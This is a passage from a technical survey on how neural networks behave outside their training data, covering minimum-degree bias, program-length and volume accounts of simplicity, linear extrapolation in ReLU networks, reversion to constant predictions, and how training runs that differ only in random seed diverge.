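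Abbe and colleagues proved that a random features model learns this function. This model is a network with one hidden layer whose weights stay at their random starting values, so training adjusts only the output weights. The model is linear in those weights, and gradient descent from zero finds the minimum-norm fit. With d inputs, the squared coefficient of any given product of k inputs in a typical hidden unit is about 1/d^k. Long products therefore have small coefficients, and building one requires large output weights, whose squares sum to roughly d^k.

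For d = 15 inputs, the product x₀x₁ has a penalty of about 15² = 225, while x₀ + x₁ − 1 has a penalty of about 15 + 15 + 1 = 31. Any mixture with a share a of the product and 1 − a of the sum also fits the data. Its penalty is 225a² + 31(1 − a)², which is lowest when a is about 0.12. The predicted output at (−1, −1) is then about −2.5. With 1,000 inputs, the best share drops to 0.002 and the output is almost exactly −3. These figures leave out constants that depend on the activation function (the nonlinear function in each hidden unit), but they show why the theorem is exact only as the number of inputs grows. The theorem also assumes that the true function depends on a fixed number of inputs.

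The activation function can weaken the effect. With ReLU, products of an odd number of inputs, three or more, contribute very little to a hidden unit's output, so a product of three is no easier to learn than a product of four. In one experiment, the true function was x₀x₁x₂ + x₀x₃x₄x₅, and x₀ was always 1 in training. A model with a polynomial activation learned the minimum-degree solution, x₁x₂ + x₃x₄x₅. The ReLU model also dropped x₀ from the first term, but it gave equal weight to the versions of the second term with and without x₀. When x₀ = −1, these two versions cancel, and the second term disappears from the output.

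#### Which networks follow it?

Abbe and colleagues also proved a version for networks without nonlinear functions, where the target is linear and one input is always 1 in training. During training, this frozen input acts like a bias, a constant the network adds. If the starting weights are tiny, the last layer's bias fits the constant part of the target first, because its gradient doesn't depend on the size of the other weights. This leaves little error to correct through the frozen input, so the trained network barely uses it. The proof covers networks with two fully connected layers and deeper networks in which each input has its own chain of weights. For deeper fully connected networks, the result is a conjecture supported by experiments.

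For other networks, the evidence is experimental. The main tests used three target functions of 15 inputs, with ten runs each. Encoder-only transformers, in which every token can receive information from every other, learned functions very close to the minimum-degree interpolator on all three. A feedforward network with four hidden layers and a very wide network with one hidden layer showed only part of this bias toward low degree, and kept some of the target's higher-degree terms. They kept more of these terms at large learning rates.

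Most language models use causal attention, in which a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. Abbe and colleagues trained models with causal attention on the product of two of 16 input bits, with one of the two fixed at +1 during training. Without positional encodings, the higher-degree share depended on the positions of the two bits. It was 0.15 or less in six of eight arrangements, but 0.55 and 0.47 in the other two. A share of one half means that the output is close to zero whenever the fixed bit is flipped to -1, so in those two cases the output matched neither the true function nor the minimum-degree one. Adding positional encodings reduced the largest share to 0.17.

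Where the bias holds, the errors can be very large. If the target is the product of all 15 input coordinates and no training example has more than ten −1s, a polynomial of degree ten fits the training data perfectly. By Abbe and colleagues' bound, its mean squared error over all possible inputs exceeds one million, although the correct output is always −1 or +1.

### Inputs with more than two values

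Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, found that the bias can disappear when inputs take more than two values. They trained a transformer on the product x₁ · x₂, with each input equal to −1, 0 or 1 and with at least one of the pair always equal to 1. The lowest-degree fit is again x₁ + x₂ − 1. The transformer instead learned a polynomial of degree four, very close to

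½(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²).

The three functions agree on all the training inputs and differ on the rest:

| Unseen input | True product | Lowest-degree fit | Transformer's fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| (−1, 0) or (0, −1) | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |

On all nine combinations, the complicated polynomial equals the smaller of x₁ and x₂. The match doesn't show that the network computes a minimum internally, but as with the sine and its polynomial, how complex the function looks depends on the terms used to write it. With inputs of −1 and +1 only, the minimum of x₁ and x₂ would also have fitted the training data and given −1 at (−1, −1), but Abbe and colleagues' transformers gave about −3.

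The Boolean experiment used a learning rate ten times lower than the other and stopped once the loss was small, so the two are not perfectly matched. At that lower rate, Pushkin and colleagues' transformer had not converged to a function after six million steps, although the product x₁x₂ seemed likely to remain its largest term. They leave open whether slower or shorter training would strengthen the bias.

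Random features models can also depart from the lowest degree, even on a very simple task. Pushkin and colleagues set the desired output to 1 for every input, with x₁ always equal to 1 in training. The constant 1 is the lowest-degree fit, but with the activation (1 + z)² and many inputs, the model converges to 3/5 + (2/5)x₁, which outputs 0.2 when x₁ is −1. With a sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, the model learned almost exactly the constant, as did a transformer.

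Two changes restore the minimum-degree rule for random features. One is to make the random hidden weights very small while keeping the number of inputs fixed. The other is to represent the input values as equally spaced points on a circle in the complex plane, which extends the pair −1 and +1 to any number of values. So training can select different solutions to the same task depending on how the symbols are encoded.

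### Changing the bias on purpose

A designer who knows something about the true function can use that knowledge to avoid the minimum-degree interpolator. In one task, Abbe and colleagues used a target that was a sum of 15 products and stayed the same when all the inputs moved one place along. The minimum-degree interpolator breaks this symmetry. When they added a penalty for changes in the output under random shuffles of the inputs, the transformer's error fell from 8.14 to 0.95. The penalty was cruder than the target's actual symmetry, which covers shifts along the sequence but not every shuffle.

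Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, changed the attention mechanism instead. They added a grid of adjustable numbers, called a logical mask, to the scores that determine how strongly each token attends to every other token, and set its starting values by hand to encourage the interactions the task requires. For x₀ · x₁ with (−1, −1) withheld, an ordinary transformer got 0% of the unseen inputs right in five runs, and one with the mask got 100%. On a sum of three pairwise products, the mask reduced the squared error on unseen inputs from about 15 to 5.4, still a large error.

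When Ma and colleagues built the same pattern into the starting values of the ordinary attention weights, accuracy on the withheld input stayed at 0% because training overwrote the pattern. The mask's extra parameters don't explain its success, since a mask with random starting values also scored 0%. A hand-made mask that training could not change succeeded in 80% of cases on average, so most of the gain came from the pattern itself.

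All this requires knowing in advance which inputs interact, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this is much harder to know for language. Their result is best read as proof that minimum degree is not a fixed property of transformers. It doesn't provide a way to find the right function when its structure is unknown.

### Short programs instead of low degrees

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed program length as a measure of complexity that, unlike polynomial degree, takes account of how a transformer works. They wrote tasks as programs in RASP-L, a small language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer, and conjectured that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. They developed the idea mainly to predict performance on inputs longer than those in training, but it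 also applies when the length is fixed.

They compared it with minimum degree on the Boolean conjunction task. The input is a string of 20 bits, and the correct output is 1 if all the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. In training, half the strings were all ones and the others had a single 0 among the first 15 bits, so the last five bits were always 1. In the test, the single 0 was always among the last five bits.

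The minimum-degree interpolator can't depend on a bit that never changes in training, because replacing that bit with the constant 1 would lower the degree or the weight on longer products. It would therefore output 1 for every test string, which is correct only for the half that were all ones, whereas the transformer got all the unseen strings right.

In RASP-L the task takes one line, which searches the string for a 0 and outputs 0 if it finds one and 1 otherwise. A program that searched only the first 15 positions would need an extra instruction to exclude the rest. Similarly, a transformer applies the same attention weights at every position, so it must learn something extra to treat the last five bits differently. A feedforward network has separate weights for each input bit, so what it learns about the 15th bit doesn't automatically apply to the 16th. Zhou and colleagues report that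 the result does not hold for feedforward networks.

Abbe and colleagues reply that the conjunction task is a "boundary case" because none of its 20 input bits is irrelevant. They trained transformers on a product of four bits with one bit frozen. With no other inputs, the transformers almost recovered the true function, but with a few irrelevant bits added, they learned the minimum-degree one instead. This supports the reply, though the experiment used a product rather than conjunction itself.

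The experiments also differ in other ways. Zhou and colleagues used causal attention and trained on only 16 of about a million possible strings, whereas Abbe and colleagues trained on every string outside the withheld region. Telling which difference matters would require a conjunction experiment with irrelevant bits, run with both kinds of attention. Zhou and colleagues say that neither theory is claimed to apply everywhere.

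Program length may also help explain the result for inputs of −1, 0 and 1, because RASP-L has a built-in minimum operation and the conjunction of several bits is their minimum. In these two experiments, the transformer's outputs matched a function that is easy to express with attention. This is suggestive at most, because by the same reasoning transformers should have given −1 for the withheld Boolean input, and they gave about −3.

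More seriously, finding the shortest program is probably infeasible for most tasks. A researcher can write a short program and show that it fits, but can't easily rule out a shorter one that behaves differently outside the training data. Zhou and colleagues also point out that one layer can sometimes carry out several lines of a program, so program length is only a rough guide to what is easy for a transformer. RASP-L is also unsuitable for numerical methods such as linear regression, which transformers can perform.

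### Counting the weights that give the same function

Another explanation of simplicity starts from the fact that many different settings of the weights compute the same function. Consider a model that predicts w · x₁ + u · v · x₂, where w, u and v can each be −1, 0 or 1. The training example is the input (1, 0) with output 1. Fitting it requires w = 1 but allows all nine combinations of u and v. The product uv is 0 in five of them, 1 in two and −1 in two. Drawing weights at random until the model fits the example would therefore produce a function that doesn't depend on x₂ with probability 5/9. If x₂ were multiplied by three such weights instead of two, the probability would be 19/27, or about 70%.

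According to the volume account, real training resembles this lottery. Functions that occupy a larger volume of weight space are easier to find, and these functions tend to be simple because a function that doesn't use some weights stays the same whatever their values. Training can therefore favor simple functions even if nothing in the procedure rewards simplicity. But the account depends on how likely each weight setting is at the start, and gradient descent doesn't draw weights at random. In the two-weight model, gradient descent goes from (0, 5) to (2, 5) every time, no matter how many other weight settings fit the data.

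Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, makes the idea of volume precise and weighs it against accuracy. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain it in terms of the Bayesian posterior, which assigns a probability to each region of weight space after n training examples. For a region around a set of weights that fits best locally, the negative logarithm of this probability is approximately

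n · ℓ + λ · log n,

plus smaller terms and a constant that is the same for every region. Here ℓ is the average training loss, and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures complexity. A lower total means a more probable region.

A low λ corresponds to a broad basin, where the weights can move a long way before the loss rises much. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and the loss is w² in one basin and w⁴ in another. The values of w with a loss below 0.0001 cover an interval of length 0.02 in the first basin and 0.2 in the second. λ is ½ for the first basin and ¼ for the second.

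The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only in proportion to log n, so the posterior can favor a simple solution when n is small and a more complex, accurate one when n is large. For example, if the simple solution's loss is 0.01 higher and its λ is 5 lower, the posterior favors it as long as n / log n is below 5 / 0.01 = 500, or up to about 4,200 examples.

But two functions that differ only outside the support have the same loss, so more data from the same distribution never reverse the preference. If their λ differs by 1, the formula favors the simpler function by a factor of about 10,000 with 10,000 examples, ignoring smaller terms. Both ℓ and λ depend only on the training distribution and the model. The formula can therefore make one solution nearly certain to be selected, even though it contains no information about which is correct outside the support.

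It is less clear whether this theory describes real training, since gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the weights that the posterior favors. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Carroll and colleagues, in which transformers learned to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. The transformers first approached a general solution with a lower estimated λ and later moved to one based on memorizing the training problems. The theory predicts this order if additional training steps act like additional data, but that is an assumption.

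### Is there a single measure of simplicity?

Simon and colleagues, writing in April 2026, list as an open problem whether deep learning minimizes any precise notion of complexity among functions with low loss. They mention program length, circuit size and weight norm as candidates. They also note that researchers have characterized the bias toward simple functions precisely only in very specific settings.

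They also suggest that a common answer might exist, because quite different architectures often learn similar functions. For instance, transformer and convolutional image generators produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. But that noise comes from the same distribution as in training, so the agreement is weak evidence about inputs outside the support. On the conjunction task, where the test inputs were outside the support, transformers and feedforward networks disagreed.

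Some of these measures are also compatible with each other. For random features models, the minimum-degree rule and the function 3/5 + (2/5)x₁ that Pushkin and colleagues found with integer inputs both follow from the minimum-norm rule. Training minimized the same quantity in both cases, and the activation function and the encoding of the inputs determined which function resulted. Even if all training turned out to minimize a single property of the weights, researchers would still have to work out, for each architecture, what function those weights compute where there are no data.

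## What do feedforward networks do far from their training data?

For feedforward networks with ReLU units, researchers have largely worked out the shape of the function far from the data. Consider a network with one input x and three hidden units that computes

ReLU(x) + 2 · ReLU(x − 1) + 2 · ReLU(x − 2).

The network's output equals x² at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and follows straight lines between those points. Each hidden unit adds one bend, at the value of x where its ReLU switches on. The last bend is at x = 2. Beyond it, the output rises along a line of slope 5 and reaches 44 at x = 10, where x² is 100. With many more units, the network could follow the curve closely up to x = 3, where the slope is about 6, but continuing in a straight line from there would still give only about 51 at x = 10.

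For any given input to a ReLU network, some hidden units are on and the others output zero. While this pattern stays the same, each layer only multiplies and adds, so the whole network computes a linear function plus a constant. The patterns divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that an input moving away from the origin in a fixed direction eventually enters one region and never leaves it, so from then on the output changes along a straight line.

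### How soon do the predictions straighten out?

We can't infer from the finite number of regions how far out the last bend is. Xu and colleagues prove a more precise result for networks with one hidden layer trained on squared error. Let v be a direction from the origin and t the distance along it. As t grows, f(tv + hv) − f(tv) approaches β · h for every h > 0, where the slope β depends on the direction and the training data. The error in the slope measured at distance t is O(1/t), so going ten times farther out reduces its upper bound about tenfold.

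This rate comes from how each hidden unit's input changes with distance. At distance t, the input is t(w · v) + c, where w holds the unit's weights and c is its bias. The input changes sign at most once, at t = −c/(w · v), and this happens at large t only if w · v is close to zero. With random weights, the share of units whose input will still change sign beyond distance t falls roughly as 1/t.

The theorem assumes the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the network is infinitely wide, its random starting weights are suitably scaled, and its training steps are infinitely small. This is the extreme case of the "lazy" networks described earlier, and the features of its linear model are the gradients of the output with respect to each weight. The neural tangent kernel is the inner product of these gradients at two inputs, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output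 at the other. Gradient descent selects the minimum-norm fit in these features. Along a ray from the origin, each feature eventually becomes linear, so their weighted sum does too.

Real networks have finite width, and Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, point out that the equivalence with a fixed kernel then breaks down because the gradients change during training. The evidence for ordinary networks therefore comes mainly from experiments. Xu and colleagues trained networks with two and four layers of weights on squares, cosines, square roots and sums of absolute values, in more than 2,000 combinations of datasets and settings. For each network they picked 5,000 random directions, recorded 100 predictions from the edge of the training data outward, and fitted a straight line to them. R², which is 1 for a perfect line, was above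 0.99 in more than 96% of cases. That threshold is fairly strict, since an exact square function over the same stretch would score about 0.96. Wu and colleagues later extended the theorem to networks with any number of layers.

Most of these networks straightened out immediately beyond the training data, but a straight line can still be a decent approximation close to that data. Suppose a car's braking distance is 49 meters at 100 km/h and grows with the square of its speed. A network that follows the curve up to 120 km/h and then continues in a straight line predicts 141 meters at 180 km/h, where the true distance is 159. At 240 km/h it predicts 212 meters instead of 282.

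The theorem covers inputs farther from the origin than the training data, but unfamiliar inputs can also be closer to the origin. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, finds that infinitely wide ReLU networks extrapolate quadratically near the origin instead of linearly.

### When is the straight line correct?

A ReLU network can stay accurate arbitrarily far from its training data only if the true function also becomes linear along every ray from the origin. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, networks failed to extrapolate squares, cosines and square roots, but with suitable settings they extrapolated the sum of absolute values, which has bends but is linear along each of these rays.

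A network needs the right training data to extrapolate even a linear target. Suppose the target is y = x, all the training inputs are positive, and the network has one hidden layer without biases. Hidden units with a negative input weight are off for every training example, so their gradients are zero and training never changes them. Only these units are on at x = −10, so the network's output there is the same as before training. That output is 0 on average over random starting weights, but the correct answer is −10. Linear regression through the origin would learn this target from a single example.

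Adding a negative example solves the problem, and Xu and colleagues prove that the same approach works in d dimensions. If the training data contain one example along each of d perpendicular directions and one in each opposite direction, a network in the tangent kernel regime learns a linear target exactly for all inputs. These 2d examples are enough because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so the bends from opposite examples cancel. When Xu and colleagues calculated the infinitely wide network's predictions for 100 randomly rotated sets of this kind, the test error was zero to machine precision.

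Few real datasets contain such carefully placed points, so Xu and colleagues also prove a more practical version. If the support of the training distribution contains a connected set that meets every direction from the origin, such as a cube around it, the network's predictions converge to the linear target as the number of examples grows. In experiments with ordinary networks, errors were small under this condition and much larger when one input was fixed at 0.1 or some inputs were always positive. Xu and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why spurious correlations are harmful. If a photo collection shows camels only in deserts, some combinations of features are missing, and the condition fails.

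### Other activation functions

Networks with different activation functions extrapolate differently. Xu and colleagues tried tanh (an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1), cosine and squaring, and found that networks extrapolated well when the activation resembled the target function. In the tanh test, the training inputs ran from −100 to 100. Tanh is within 0.01% of its limits by x = 5, so the network only had to continue a constant. They found that tanh networks needed such a wide training range to extrapolate well. Cosine networks were so hard to train that the researchers tested them only on targets with one or two inputs.

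Networks with a squaring activation extrapolated a quadratic target well when they had two layers of weights, but not when they had four. The four-layer network computes a polynomial of degree eight. A leftover term of 0.0001x⁸ is negligible at x = 1 but adds 39 at x = 5, where x² is only 25. A nonlinearity that suits the target can therefore still hurt extrapolation if the network applies it in too many layers.

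Wu and colleagues study networks that multiply the outputs of hidden units together, and prove that these extrapolate along a ray as polynomials instead of straight lines. They also state that such a network recovers any quadratic target from examples at 1 and −1 along each coordinate. This can't hold for targets with products of different inputs, such as x₁x₂, which is zero at all those points and so produces the same training data as the constant 0.

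In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) compared three common activations by training networks with 64 hidden units on x² between −3 and 3. Beyond that range, the ReLU network continued in straight lines. The sigmoid network leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although x² is 9 at the edge of the data. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use, was less predictable. A single GELU unit is nearly linear on one side and nearly zero on the other, so one might expect the network to also flatten out on one side.

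The network's output grew on both sides because it had 34 units with positive input weights, which grow to the right, and 30 with negative input weights, which grow to the left. At x = 200 and x = −200 it gave about 1,100 and 1,180, while the true value is 40,000 at both. Of 15 such networks, 14 grew on both sides, and the exception had ended training with only positive input weights. Between 3 and 6, though, the GELU network was closer to the true curve than the other two.

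#### How quickly do bounded units level off?

In *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) prove that a tanh or sigmoid network with one input approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input goes to infinity in either direction. They contrast this with physical laws, which can hold in conditions very different from those in which scientists first tested them. The rate depends on the trained weights, so the result doesn't establish where the leveling off begins. For example, even if all the training data lay between −1 and 1, a unit computing tanh(0.01x) would still give 0.46 at x = 50, close to the 0.5 given by the line 0.01x.

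They also trained a sum of sigmoid networks of different depths, expecting the variety to improve extrapolation. Outside the training range, this reduced mean squared error from a standard network's 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine but raised it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on a tanh. On electricity data, it reduced the error by 23% for the shortest forecast and 1% for the longest. This evidence is thin, since it comes from four synthetic functions and one real dataset, with results averaged over three runs. Their theorem implies that the combined network must also level off eventually, so it can't follow a sine forever.

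#### Layer normalization

Designers can also prevent runaway predictions with layer normalization, which subtracts the mean from a layer's activations and divides them by their standard deviation. Multiplying all the activations by ten therefore doesn't change the result. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that if an infinitely wide, fully connected network has one such step anywhere, then after training on any fixed dataset, its output averaged over random starting weights stays within a finite limit for every input. Without normalization, this average grows without limit for some datasets.

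The guarantee depends on training as well as architecture. Ziomek and colleagues show that some weights fit the training data perfectly and still give arbitrarily large outputs, even with layer normalization. Gradient descent in the tangent kernel regime doesn't converge to those weights.

Predictions can be bounded and still be wrong. In experiments with two hidden layers of 128 units, ordinary ReLU networks continued the local trend at the edge of the data, while networks with layer normalization soon leveled off, whether the target was a sine, a parabola or a straight line. Normalization therefore prevented errors from runaway growth, but it also caused errors on the straight line, where continuing the trend was correct.

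### Building the right nonlinearity into the network

If feedforward networks extrapolate only linear functions well, a designer can try to set up the task so that they only have to learn linear functions. Xu and colleagues tested this with graph neural networks, which process nodes joined by edges. In each round, a small feedforward network computes a message from each of a node's neighbors, and the graph network combines these messages, usually by adding them.

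One task was to find the length of the shortest path from a starting node. The standard algorithm repeatedly updates each node's distance from the start by adding each neighbor's distance to the length of the connecting edge and keeping the smallest sum. For example, if one neighbor has distance 3 and a connecting edge of length 4, and another has distance 5 and a connecting edge of length 1, the sums are 7 and 6, so the node's distance is 6. If the network combines messages from neighbors by taking their minimum, its feedforward part only has to learn addition. If the network adds the messages instead, the feedforward part has to produce the minimum, which is not a linear function.

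Xu and colleagues trained both versions on graphs with 20 to 40 nodes and edge lengths from 1 to 5, then tested them on graphs with 50 to 70 nodes and edge lengths up to 10. Only the version with the minimum extrapolated well. They also trained networks to find the maximum degree, the largest number of edges at any node, using graphs with 20 to 30 nodes for training and 50 to 100 for testing. Taking a maximum over the nodes worked much better than taking a sum.

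They also prove that a simple network with the maximum built in learns to compute maximum degree correctly for all graphs, provided the training graphs vary enough. This condition fails if all the training graphs are rings, because every node in a ring has exactly two edges. Networks trained on rings did have larger errors than those trained on trees or random graphs. For shortest paths, errors were larger when the training graphs had very few or very many edges.

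In a third task, the networks had to predict the motion of bodies under gravity. Given masses, positions and velocities, they extrapolated poorly to masses and distances outside the training data. Xu and colleagues then added one feature for each pair of bodies, equal to the mass of the other body times its displacement, divided by the cube of the distance between them. This feature contained no new information, but it made the rest of the calculation nearly linear, and extrapolation improved.

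Their general hypothesis is that a network can extrapolate when its architecture or input features supply the nonlinear steps of a solution and its trainable parts need to learn only the linear ones. They prove this only for a simplified version of the maximum-degree task. The approach also requires much prior knowledge, since the feature added in the gravity task is Newton's law up to a constant. The choice of architecture or features made much less difference on familiar data, as Aguilar and colleagues also found with their periodic features for the sine. A designer might therefore not notice that the right nonlinearity was missing.

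Rocha and colleagues claim more broadly that a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if what it computes has the same structure as the process that generated the data. In their account, the architecture must be able to represent the true function exactly, and the training data must determine which of the representable functions is correct. A ReLU network trained on both sides of zero can learn the absolute value of x and extrapolate it almost perfectly. It can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if the training data cover only three of them, nothing in the data leads it to produce the other 47.

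The two conditions help predict failures, but the support for the broader claim is mostly argument, and the tests on curves are small and one-dimensional. The claim also concerns exact correctness, while many applications need only a good approximation. Adcock and colleagues note that trained networks in scientific computing often generalize much farther from their training data than pessimistic guarantees imply.

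### Reversion to a constant

Most of these experiments used small inputs and numerical targets. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied images and text in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, and found that predictions tended toward a constant as the inputs became less familiar. This constant was often close to the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that minimizes training loss if the network ignores its input. That prediction is the average training output for squared error, and the frequency of each label in the training data for a classifier trained to predict probabilities.

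The experiments used eight datasets. Seven contained images, including ordinary photographs and pictures of household objects, skin lesions, and faces labeled by age. The eighth contained Amazon reviews. The unfamiliar inputs included photographs with artificial noise, sketches of familiar objects, new subtypes of familiar classes, and skin images from other countries. Most of the networks were convolutional, but the one for the reviews was a transformer.

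Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. Their unfamiliarity score was the average probability the classifier gave to the correct answer on test inputs. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. They also measured the distance between the network's predictions and the optimal constant solution, using squared differences for numerical outputs and KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) for probabilities. This distance fell fairly consistently across datasets and loss functions as the unfamiliarity score rose.

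Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the score has limits. A test set made up entirely of one type of training image would score high even though all of it lies inside the support. The evidence is also weaker for text than for images. To make the reviews more unfamiliar, they kept only those that the model had misclassified, and a model is often less confident about its mistakes anyway.

They think this happens because unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals inside the network. After training, each layer's weights respond strongly to only a few directions, and the features of training images lie mostly along them. Features of unfamiliar images overlap less with these directions, so they shrink as they pass through the layers. The output then depends mainly on the biases, the constants that the network adds regardless of the input. When Kang and colleagues set the features in a late layer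 to zero, leaving only the effect of the biases, the output was close to the optimal constant solution.

They measured the shrinking in networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In models that predicted both a value and its uncertainty, the predicted uncertainty rose for unfamiliar inputs, so the effect was not simply that all outputs became small. The theoretical support is less complete. In a simplified network, the final bias depends on the labels of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. It matches the optimal constant solution only if those examples have roughly the same mix of labels as the whole dataset.

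Some inputs move predictions away from the constant. Adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to cause an error, did this in an MNIST classifier and had larger features than ordinary images at every layer. In the age dataset, blurring the photographs moved predictions toward the constant, but adding speckled noise moved them away from it and raised the predicted ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network may have treated the uneven texture as wrinkles.

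Reverting to a constant output is cautious only if that output is a cautious prediction. If 95% of the scans in a medical dataset are healthy, a network that reverts to the label frequencies will classify an unfamiliar scan as healthy with 95% confidence. Kang and colleagues created a better default by training a network to predict the reward for each possible action, with 1 point for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for choosing any one label is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so a network that reverts to the averages will abstain. In tests on four datasets, this network abstained more often as inputs became less familiar, while a standard classifier almost never abstained.

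### Distance and direction

One way to reconcile straight-line growth with reversion to a constant is to separate distance from direction. The theorem by Xu and colleagues applies to inputs that move farther along a fixed direction. In the image experiments, pixel values stay within a limited range and mostly the pattern changes.

A linear model can illustrate the difference. Suppose that in training the first input coordinate varies between −1 and 1 and the second is always 0, and that the trained model has weights (1, 0) and bias b. The input (10, 0) gives 10 + b, while (0, 10) gives only b. Both inputs are 10 units from the origin, but only the first lies along a direction in which the training data varied. If the first coordinate averages zero in training, b is also the average training output, and therefore the constant prediction that minimizes squared error.

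This linear model is only an illustration, since it has no layers in which features could shrink. Like the earlier two-weight model, it depends on the second weight having started at zero. But the measurements by Kang and colleagues are consistent with it. Features of unfamiliar images overlapped less with the directions the weights responded to, while adversarial changes, which are chosen to affect the output as much as possible, produced larger features. A direct test would vary distance and direction separately in the same trained network.

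Rocha and colleagues reconcile these results differently, pointing out that probabilities can't grow without limit and that normalization layers keep activations bounded. The networks that diverge do differ in these ways, but that can't be the whole explanation. Kang and colleagues also found reversion in networks with unbounded numerical outputs, and saw similar shrinking in networks without normalization. A limit on probabilities also doesn't explain why they return to the label frequencies instead of approaching 0 or 1.

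Hein and colleagues prove that the confidence of almost any ReLU classifier approaches 100% as an input is scaled up in almost any direction. The classifier computes a score for each class, then exponentiates and normalizes the scores to get probabilities. If there are two classes and scaling the input by t makes the gap between their scores 0.5t, the confidence is 62% at t = 1 and 99.3% at t = 10. Dividing all the scores by a constant is a common correction for overconfidence, but confidence still approaches 100% at larger values of t.

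This theorem also covers unfamiliar directions. The output in the linear illustration stays constant in such a direction only because the weight is exactly zero, whereas a real network will usually have some small response. With a second weight of 0.01, the input (0, 10) gives 0.1 + b, which still looks like reversion to the constant, but (0, 10,000) gives 100 + b. The same network can therefore appear to revert at moderate distances and diverge much farther out. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values can't increase indefinitely.

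The adversarial examples show that networks can still be confidently wrong about images within the normal range of pixel values. Hein and colleagues therefore filled half of each training batch with noise images and trained the network to give every class the same probability on them. Confidence remained high on some images very close to the noise, so they also searched around each noise image for the image with the highest confidence and trained on that. This reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated image datasets, while accuracy on the original task stayed about the same.

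Another remedy is to change the architecture. Hein and colleagues prove that a radial basis function network, whose hidden units respond only near particular training points, gives almost equal probabilities to all classes when an input is far from every training point.

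## Does the same training data produce the same behavior every time?

Training uses random numbers to set the starting weights, to order the examples and, in networks with dropout, to choose which hidden units to switch off at each step. A fixed calculation produces all these numbers from one integer, the random seed. Running the same code with a different seed changes the trained weights, even though the data and settings stay the same.

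Changing either the starting weights or the data order alone seems to produce most of the variation in loss between training runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured this variation in the final loss of a language model with 300 million parameters. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the starting weights differed, 0.0072 when only the data order differed, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and added together, the standard deviation with both would be about 0.0105. These estimates are rough because each condition had only five runs.

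These differences are small because held-out data come from the training distribution. Runs that have learned the task well give nearly the right outputs there, so they nearly agree. They can still disagree outside the support. In the earlier two-weight model, a different starting weight changed a prediction from 2 to 7 without affecting the loss.

### Agreement on the support, disagreement in the gaps

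Müller and colleagues describe this contrast in Bayesian terms. With unlimited fresh training examples, the function with the lowest possible loss gives each answer y its true probability for the input x, which is p(x, y)/p(x). All runs that approach the lowest loss therefore approach the same function on the support. Outside the support, p(x, y) and p(x) are both zero, so the ratio is undefined and the runs have no common target.

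The main experiments test in-context learning, in which a transformer receives example points as part of its input and predicts another point without changing its weights. The points in each training input came from one randomly chosen function, plus noise. The best prediction is then an average over all the functions that could have produced the points, weighted by how probable each is given those points. This average can look unlike anything in the training data. A transformer trained only on step functions predicted smooth curves, because averaging many steps at slightly different positions produces a slope. Another, trained on sine curves and straight lines, could fit a slightly tilted sine. In both cases, the exact Bayesian calculation gave nearly the same curve. The noise could have produced any pattern of points, so these inputs were improbable but still inside the support.

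The 100 networks described earlier differed only in their seeds. They learned the inputs 0 and 1 but disagreed in between, outside the support. When Müller and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the training inputs, the networks agreed much more closely. The noise put the whole interval inside the support, even though only about one training example in 300,000 fell between 0.45 and 0.55.

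### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a similar pattern in natural language. They fine-tuned BERT, Google's 2018 language model, 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Every run used the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

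On MNLI's ordinary test sentences, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. All the copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all were wrong on 526.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test in which word overlap can be misleading and guessing would give 50% accuracy. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with an average of 19%. On pairs where a phrase such as "behind the manager" came between the subject and the verb, accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

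The HANS sentences come from a different distribution than MNLI but may still lie within its support, since MNLI also contains some pairs in which the sentences share many words and the first doesn't imply the second. The result shows that runs can disagree widely even about inputs that may only be rare in training. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit the training data equally well, so small random differences determine which one a run reaches. They expected runs to vary even more if pretraining were repeated too.

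### Adding numbers with up to 100 digits

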